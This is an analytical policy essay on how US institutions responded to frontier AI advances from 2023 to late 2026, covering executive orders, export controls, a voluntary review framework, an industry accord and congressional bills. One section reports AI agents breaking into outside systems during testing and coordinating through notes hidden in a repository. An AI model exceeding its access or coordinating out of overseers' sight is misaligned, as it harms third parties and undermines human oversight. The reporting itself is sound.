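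The best evidence that ChatGPT mattered is that the focus of policy changed. The Blueprint was mainly about discrimination, privacy and automated decisions, and had no special rules for the most capable models. A year later, the reporting duties, the Bletchley summit and both institutes were all about those models. People who had advised the White House also told CNN that they had worried about its lack of attention to AI before 2023. ChatGPT and the warnings that followed therefore probably caused most of the new interest in frontier models and made the government move much faster. Officials used mostly old tools, as Kingdon would have predicted, relying on the Defense Production Act, an existing standards agency and promises from companies.

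This response was not universal. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers before and after ChatGPT's release. Its preliminary results showed that academics led the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

### The revocation and DeepSeek's R1

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda he rescinded that day, which suggests that the decision did not come from a new study of AI. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order because it said the order held back innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. Three days later, Trump issued an order (Federal Register, 2025) that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed officials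 to review everything done under Biden's order.

When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the rule on quarterly reports had never taken effect, and neither had a related one that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* explains that the Biden administration had proposed both rules but finished neither in almost 15 months. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) nevertheless reported that the revocation immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements.

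AI systems were much more capable in January 2025 than when Biden signed the order, yet federal policy became looser. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments regulate more as capability grows. The election is the obvious explanation, although Biden's own priorities had also started to shift. In September 2024 his officials met AI executives mainly to discuss data centers and electricity, and a week before leaving office he signed an order to speed up data center construction.

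The next big milestone came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 on the day Trump took office. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, and DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the main training run for R1's base model, excluding earlier research. Investors worried that AI might need fewer expensive chips than they had assumed, and on January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Trump called its release a "wake-up call" for American industry and said companies had to focus on "competing to win".

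Donelan had compared ChatGPT to Sputnik to justify a safety institute, while Andreessen made the comparison with R1 to describe a race. Andreessen's use fits the history better, because the United States responded to the Soviet satellite's launch in 1957 by creating NASA and spending more on science.

R1 led to some binding rules. Within about two weeks, Italy's data protection authority had ordered a block on DeepSeek's app, and Australia, Taiwan and Texas had banned it from government devices. These rules addressed privacy and Chinese influence, and did not cover equally capable American models. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 was released, so R1 could not have caused the revocation, and he signed his "dominance" order before the stock market fell. R1 probably strengthened a policy that the new administration had already chosen.

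### Paris, the AI Action Plan and the renamed institutes

The summits had begun to shift their focus from safety toward innovation before R1. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made new safety commitments, but *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) notes that the hosts also added innovation to the agenda. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and French President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of investment. About 60 countries and organizations signed the final statement. The United States and Britain refused, though Britain said this was partly because the text said too little about national security.

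Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days later and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". It directed CAISI to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers, and to look for hidden vulnerabilities in "adversary AI systems". CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September.

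People disagreed about how much the new name mattered. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission". MacKenzie's organization, ARI, had campaigned to preserve the institute, so it had reason to play down the change. Still, the remaining tests were those most relevant to catastrophic risk.

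The AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, was similarly mixed. It called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and, after Congress had rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, proposed withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" ones. But Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* found considerable continuity with Biden's approach. The plan mostly avoided the word "safety" and imposed no duties on developers, but it called for CAISI to evaluate models for national security risks and proposed a center through which labs and the government could share incident reports.

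### What was binding and what lasted

| Measure | Binding on developers? | What happened to it | Use in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company commitments, July 2023 | No | Left to each company after January 2025 | The White House again chose a voluntary accord |
| Order 14110's reporting duties | Yes, through one survey | Revoked in January 2025 | California's SB 53 has the same compute threshold |
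| Bletchley Declaration | No | The US and Britain rejected the Paris statement | Bengio's group published a second full report |
| Senate forums | No | No law followed | Little visible |
| British institute | No | Renamed in February 2025 | Tests models before release |
| American institute | No | Renamed in June 2025 | Tests models as CAISI |
| AI Action Plan | No | Remained federal policy | Supports CAISI's security tests |

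In the United States, only one federal measure bound frontier developers because of what their models might do, and Biden's successor ended it. Biden had used an executive order because it was fast and didn't need Congress, which meant the next president could revoke it just as quickly, also without Congress.

The American institute survived partly because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers, so it didn't depend on that order. It also had industry support. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among more than 45 organizations that had asked Congress to give it a permanent legal basis. They might have been less supportive of an agency that could block their products.

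The institutes were probably the most useful result of the ChatGPT period. When the White House asked companies in June 2026 to let the government assess frontier models before release, it already had CAISI, which had experience testing them. An agency that started hiring that month would have struggled to complete a serious test within the 30 days the order allowed. But Just Security had warned in 2025 that CAISI still needed adequate funding and a basis in statute, while the administration's cuts to the federal workforce were often falling on younger employees with technical skills.

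## How the White House reacted to the AI advances of 2026

A presidential election explains most of the change in US policy on frontier AI in 2025, but not the change in 2026, when the president who had revoked Biden's order set up a government review of new models before their release. 2026 is therefore a clearer test than the ChatGPT period of whether advances in AI cause governments to act. The evidence that they did is good for the spring but much weaker for the autumn.

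### Mythos and the change of course

Anthropic announced Mythos in April but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The announcement was both a capability milestone and a warning from the company that built the model. The timing was awkward for the administration because the Pentagon had recently blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that designation and use the company's new models.

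By May 5 the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it. On May 5 the Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

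Axios concluded that AI had crossed a threshold no administration could ignore, as people who expect milestones to force governments to act would predict. The evidence for this is unusually good. An administration that had spent more than a year removing AI rules changed direction within weeks. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress also traces the change to Mythos, although this liberal think tank agrees with the White House about very little. Both accounts attribute the change to what the model could do rather than to any harm it had done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by early May, so Anthropic's restraint could no longer keep such abilities out of circulation.

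But the milestone was in hacking, a danger that the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies already dealt with every day, so nobody had to decide whether Mythos was close to AGI.

According to an anonymous blog post, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the White House abruptly cancelled the order's signing ceremony on May 21 after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the voluntary review. An anonymous blog is poor evidence for a private conversation, but EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that company representatives had opposed a longer review period because it would slow their releases. Mythos seems to have prompted the order, but opponents of regulation still influenced its contents.

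### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2. Its full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides, using these tests, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

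- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access

The 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which in turn comes before the public release. A company that took part could therefore wait well over a month before selling its model to the public. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

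Most of the other provisions also concern hacking. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and prosecutors were to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order doesn't mention biological weapons, which were among the main concerns of Biden's order. It doesn't mention Mythos either, but its narrow focus is further evidence that Mythos prompted it. If the White House had become more concerned about AI safety in general, it would probably have issued a broader order.

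Biden's order relied on a compute threshold, whereas Trump's relies on a test of dangerous capability. The public can't see what level of capability meets the test or how officials measure it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review could fail if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also came with no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

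Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum to speed up the use of AI for national security. It directed defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The government wanted both to inspect the new models and to use them, much as the Cairo Review had predicted.

### The export controls on Anthropic

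At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its newly released public version, Fable 5. The president had disclaimed any licensing requirement only ten days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to exclude only foreigners, so by midnight it had disabled both models for every user in the world, as R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts.

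The department used an unusual mix of legal powers. One provision it cited covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. But according to the essay for the Harvard Law Review, the order applied to nearly everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, and the department did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic had a plausible defense, because the export rules exempt some software that is already widely available.

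R Street, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls need something physical to control. Inspectors can track a machine by its serial number, but a model on a server can have users anywhere. The objection is sound with regard to exports, but it matters less if officials mainly wanted to get the model offline, which the letter achieved that night.

About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent another letter that lifted the license requirement for certain named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The remaining controls ended on June 30. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* attributes the decision to impose the controls to a "frenzied process". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed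 the action and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The release of the two models clearly prompted the letter, which arrived shortly afterwards, but it is much less clear why. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific national security reason, and Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor its rationale. Officials may have feared what the models could do, and may also have been more willing to act because Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since February. The Center for American Progress raises the second possibility but concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

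Four days after the letter, the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested that this "chaotic" ban might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Next, on June 26, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of partners, saying publicly that the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began a post about the change with "Bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. OpenAI's statement is very strong evidence that the government's request was the immediate cause of the limited release.

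Accounts differ about who chose the partners. OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean little more than sending a list. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. If RANE is right, officials were deciding which organizations could use a commercial product. They had certainly done so for Mythos the same week, because Lutnick's letter named the organizations.

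The restriction on GPT-5.6 continued into July. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, 12 days after the limited one. OpenAI had already objected to the precedent, saying that giving the government this kind of role should not become "the long-term default".

Officials had not yet written the voluntary framework, which was due by August 1, so in June and July they were managing a release without a settled procedure. OpenAI complied anyway. The Center for American Progress attributes this partly to what had just happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, because AI executives would have known from that month's news that a company could lose its best model overnight.

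A bank or software company that gets early access to a powerful model can find its own flaws before attackers do, and it may also get ahead of its competitors. The Center for American Progress is concerned that an administration could secretly give the model to one political party before an election and withhold it from the other, or delay a company whose rival the president's family has invested in. These examples are hypothetical, and the organization doesn't present evidence that any such abuse took place.

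### The unpublished framework

The White House presented its framework on August 4 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. What outsiders know comes mostly from people familiar with the discussions, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. According to these accounts:

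- It covers closed models (ones whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state-of-the-art and present national security risks.
- Developers can submit a covered model for up to 30 days, when it is as close to launch-ready as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, not a single agency.
- The government holds the model in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.

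According to a person familiar with the briefing, officials had not clearly defined either of these last two conditions. The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Washington worries about these Chinese models more than most, but a voluntary American review would probably have little influence over them anyway. Smaller American developers of open models feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

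The limit on employees' access may be the most important term if the reports are correct. Companies often use a model internally long before they sell it, and most regulatory proposals ignore that period. But a review of a model that is ready to launch would begin after much of that internal use had happened.

By August, companies had begun to report that their AI agents had broken into outside systems, but the June order had already set an August 1 deadline for the framework, so Mythos was still the underlying cause. The incidents might have influenced individual terms, such as the limit on employees' access, but nobody can check this without the framework's text or earlier drafts.

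### How a voluntary scheme can work as licensing

The administration denies that it has created a licensing system. The June order explicitly disclaims one, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that officials have stressed the framework is voluntary. On paper, a company could decline the review and launch its model the next day.

Critics with very different politics think the denial is misleading. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to regulate frontier AI, while Adam Thierer of R Street has usually wanted less regulation. Both call the arrangement "de facto" licensing, and Thierer expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Their argument depends on what could happen to a company that refuses.

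Export control is the strongest power behind the framework. The Commerce Department had already used private letters like the one it sent Anthropic to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Law explains that the June letter extended this method from transfers of technology to the mere use of a model. The department needed no new law and, according to Kessler, no agreement from other agencies.

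The government can also use its position as a customer to damage a company. The Pentagon's attempt to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk led to a long fight in the federal courts. Such a designation can discourage other contractors from using a company's products. The Defense Production Act was another threat in February, although most of its powers were due to expire on September 30.

Refusing could therefore cost a company far more than a 30-day delay would. A frontier model earns most of its money while it is ahead of its competitors, and a shutdown of 18 days, like Anthropic's, uses up part of that lead. Lawyers might eventually show the order was illegal, but by then customers could have switched to another model. Even a company with good legal arguments may find it cheaper to wait for approval.

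The government would be in a weaker legal position if it made the review compulsory. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block one. A voluntary review is harder to challenge in court because the company has agreed to it. The June order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The word "voluntary" may therefore protect the review from legal challenge as much as it protects companies.

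Secrecy makes the framework even harder to challenge. A developer can't easily argue that its model falls outside the framework without knowing what the framework covers. A competitor can't show that officials treated two companies differently, and an organization without early access can't find out the criteria. More than two months after the August meeting, the framework's text was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, added that outsiders couldn't tell whether it prevented companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models before release.

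Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing the hacking tests could help attackers or help developers tune their models to the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a general threshold based on compute or capability, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them. Publishing the threshold seems unlikely to reduce security.

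The critics sometimes overstate their case. The Center for American Progress writes that the administration is "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", but the June letter gave no specific reason, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic had refused a request before the letter arrived. One order and one staged release are also limited evidence of a system. The arrangement worked like licensing for GPT-5.6, but it is uncertain whether it would for a company determined to refuse.

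### The agents' break-ins and the September warnings

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that one or more of their models had broken into another organization's systems during testing. In Meta's case, a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model then found a weakness in an outside service and made unauthorized changes. The contractor insisted that the model had not escaped a secure environment.

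OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to behavior that began in early May, when agents struggling with security tasks started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time the notes became a kind of message board where agents shared partial solutions and divided up work. This behavior began about a month before Trump signed his order, but OpenAI told the public about it too late to affect the order.

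Britain's AI Security Institute also reported 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its own tests in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Weeks earlier, Washington had restricted and then allowed the release of models from the same two families. Judging the American reviewers by these results is slightly unfair, because the institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

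More cases followed. By the end of September Anthropic had reported four, and one of OpenAI's involved Australia's Medicare system. These incidents fit the definition of a warning shot quite well, because they did limited harm and made visible a danger that had seemed speculative to many people outside the field. They also exposed a gap in the August framework, which concentrates on models that are ready for launch. Most of the break-ins happened during testing, so a review just before release would not have prevented them.

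Warnings from inside the industry added to the pressure. The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate on September 16 cited whistleblowers as well as the break-ins. President Trump had dismissed the alarm over AI as a "hoax" in a post on September 14, a clear sign that neither the incidents nor the warnings had persuaded him that binding rules were necessary. Alexandr Wang's warning about superintelligence came only in November.

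### The accord of September 29

Fifteen days after the "hoax" post, Trump hosted the leaders of the AI industry at the White House and signed a two-page document with six of their companies. The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which later accounts list as SpaceX). Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the voluntary commitments of 2023, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to put in place:

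1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
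4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the people responsible for the other three and receives their reports.

The accord is more demanding than the promises of 2023, mainly because it involves outside auditors and boards of directors. It also covers training, so it could apply to the kind of testing accident that the August framework does not cover. But it contains no deadlines or penalties, and it states that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

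The wording about unintended access is good evidence that the summer's incidents influenced the accord. Three of the six signatories had recently disclosed incidents of this kind, and Mascellino makes the same connection. It is harder to say whether the incidents caused the accord or only supplied some of its content. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and campaigners were demanding mandatory audits. A company that expected Congress to consider such audits had a reason to promise voluntary ones first. The president also had a reason to want an agreement that looked like action but created no new regulations.

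As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, the accord's title uses Trump's new name for AI in general, which he made official the same day in *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The title therefore doesn't show that the government believed superintelligence had arrived.

### The Super Intelligence Force

CBS News reported that Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That is a much wider range of groups than the handful of companies that discussed the August framework.

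The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. It is also supposed to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The announcement came five days after the accord, so the Force was probably created to follow it up, and no new capability or incident is needed to explain it.

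The Force's first concrete result came on December 3, when it met the six signatories. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments that the White House published that evening:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
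| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because journalists can ask each company on January 1 who its auditor is. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start without a standard, because the companies have until the end of January to write their minimum standards.

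The meeting took place the same week that disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic raised fears about encryption. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the Force and the companies said in a joint statement that recent advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography. That statement is compatible with the NSA's call for immediate upgrades, because replacing encryption across the economy takes years and an agency may want to start long before anyone can break the encryption now in use.

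The disclosures clearly prompted the joint statement. They explain the deadlines much less well, because the deadlines apply to promises from September and would do little to protect encrypted data. Officials could have planned the meeting weeks earlier. Someone who read only that week's headlines might still conclude that an AI breakthrough had forced the White House to regulate the industry.

The companies' pledges to the president remain voluntary, and the accord doesn't specify what happens if a company misses a deadline. However, the Commerce Department still has the export powers it used against Anthropic in June.

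## Why Congress has not passed a frontier AI law

In 2026 the White House restricted one company's models and obtained promises from six companies, but only Congress can create a general rule that the next president can't simply cancel. In September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry. As of December 4, Congress had passed none of those meant to control the dangers of frontier models.

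### Where the bills stopped

A bill normally goes first to a committee, whose members can amend it and vote on whether to send it on. The leaders of the House or Senate then decide whether the full chamber will vote on it. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so usually neither party can pass one alone. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one ends on January 3, 2027.

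In the House, the main obstacle was getting AI bills from committee to the floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, largely controls which bills do. He said on September 15 that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, although the main bipartisan bills didn't propose a moratorium. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Johnson had signaled the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after Election Day.

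The Senate was at an earlier stage. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. But the majority leader, John Thune, who was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, wasn't sure it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, didn't expect a vote, citing the tight schedule. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was outside the negotiations and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

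Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, even though current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about existential risks from AI a week earlier and AI agents had carried out break-ins over the summer. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and several proposals, but the politics stream was missing.

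President Trump was a large part of the reason. In his "hoax" post the day before, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Republican leaders had little reason to spend scarce floor time on a bill he might veto. But two weeks later he signed an accord that said legislation might eventually make sense, so a veto is not certain.

Solender observes that the parties cooperate most often during crises, and cites the Congress of 2021–22, which passed laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. I don't think this helps the case for AI legislation much, because neither crisis had much to do with roads or guns.

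### The July FRONTIER Act

The bill with the most detailed public history began as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft, released on June 4, proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups all found reasons to oppose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors fixed its sweeping override of state laws.

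They introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with two more members from each party, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the ones above it in this table:

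| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed private verifier, which reports at least every six months |

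A company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier, so a well-funded startup with no sales would have only the lightest duties, as under California's law. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is strange for the compute threshold given how quickly algorithms improve.

The verifiers would go beyond the auditor's job of checking whether a company had followed its own policy, and judge whether its precautions were adequate, including for models it used only internally. The bill considers precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Regulators often make such trade-offs, but here they could measure neither the benefits nor the risk very well, and a developer could argue that the prospect of curing diseases justifies a great deal of risk. Verifiers would also propose their own tests when applying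 for a license, so the scheme's quality would depend on how strictly the Commerce Department reviewed those applications.

The Commerce Secretary could halt a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The procedure has three main steps:

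1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The department must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons, which lasts 90 days and is renewable.

Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

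The bill would also take power from the executive branch. This procedure would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the department could not have used export controls against Anthropic on that ground, and it would have had to send Congress a copy of any emergency order within three days. But officials might still have been able to use export law if they gave a different reason, such as access by foreign militaries.

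The override of state laws was the most contentious part. The July text overrides state requirements for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting that concern catastrophic risk, but not general consumer protection laws or child protection rules. In September, Roll Call reported that the override would last three years, but the bill contains no end date.

### The other proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory testing in September 2025, well before Mythos. Their bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program, some of it classified. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, developers of high-compute models could not release them without complying, and violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The ban seems to depend on whether a company cooperates with the tests, not on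 how its model performs. The bill leaves the harder decisions for later. According to the text on congress.wiki, the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, and the program would develop options for superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

A narrower bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. This could help after a model had started causing trouble, if officials found out in time and the model was still running on its developer's computers.

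Three stronger proposals followed the November election. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte, though she says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues compare the terms of the three proposals, which appear in the last rows of the table below.

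| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop a model | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Release is illegal for developers that don't comply | No override |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | The government, if a model is dangerous | Stronger laws survive |
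| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The government, which must approve each advanced model before release | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger laws survive |

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but the SAFE AI Act does. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before release. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could limit the pace of capability growth and require a certain level of human oversight.

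Private testers could probably hire faster and pay better than a federal agency, but a tester that depends on one of a handful of AI companies for its income has a reason to keep that company happy. Government testers avoid this problem, but Congress would have to fund them every year and pay enough to compete with the AI companies for staff.

None of these bills' main requirements would take effect quickly. The SAFE AI Act has an 18-month delay, and the July FRONTIER Act isn't much faster. It would give developers a year to publish their frameworks. The Commerce Department could take 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest companies would then have a year from the first license to hire one, for a total of about 18 months. Under both bills, however, emergency orders would be available almost immediately.

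### Why licensing probably needs a statute

Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. This is partly true, and the government used some of that power in June when it issued an order to Anthropic. But an order to one company is much easier to defend than a requirement that every developer get permission before releasing a frontier model.

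The main obstacle is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. Licensing an industry this large would almost certainly qualify, and neither export law nor the Defense Production Act mentions licenses for AI models. The administration could reply that national security is different, citing Justice Brett Kavanaugh's 2025 statement that the Court had not applied the doctrine in that area. But in February 2026 the Court ruled that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, so an appeal to foreign affairs may not be enough.

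A statute would largely solve that problem, but it could still violate the First Amendment. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights, or the text it produces, count as protected speech. If they do, the government would need strong reasons and a careful procedure to restrict them.

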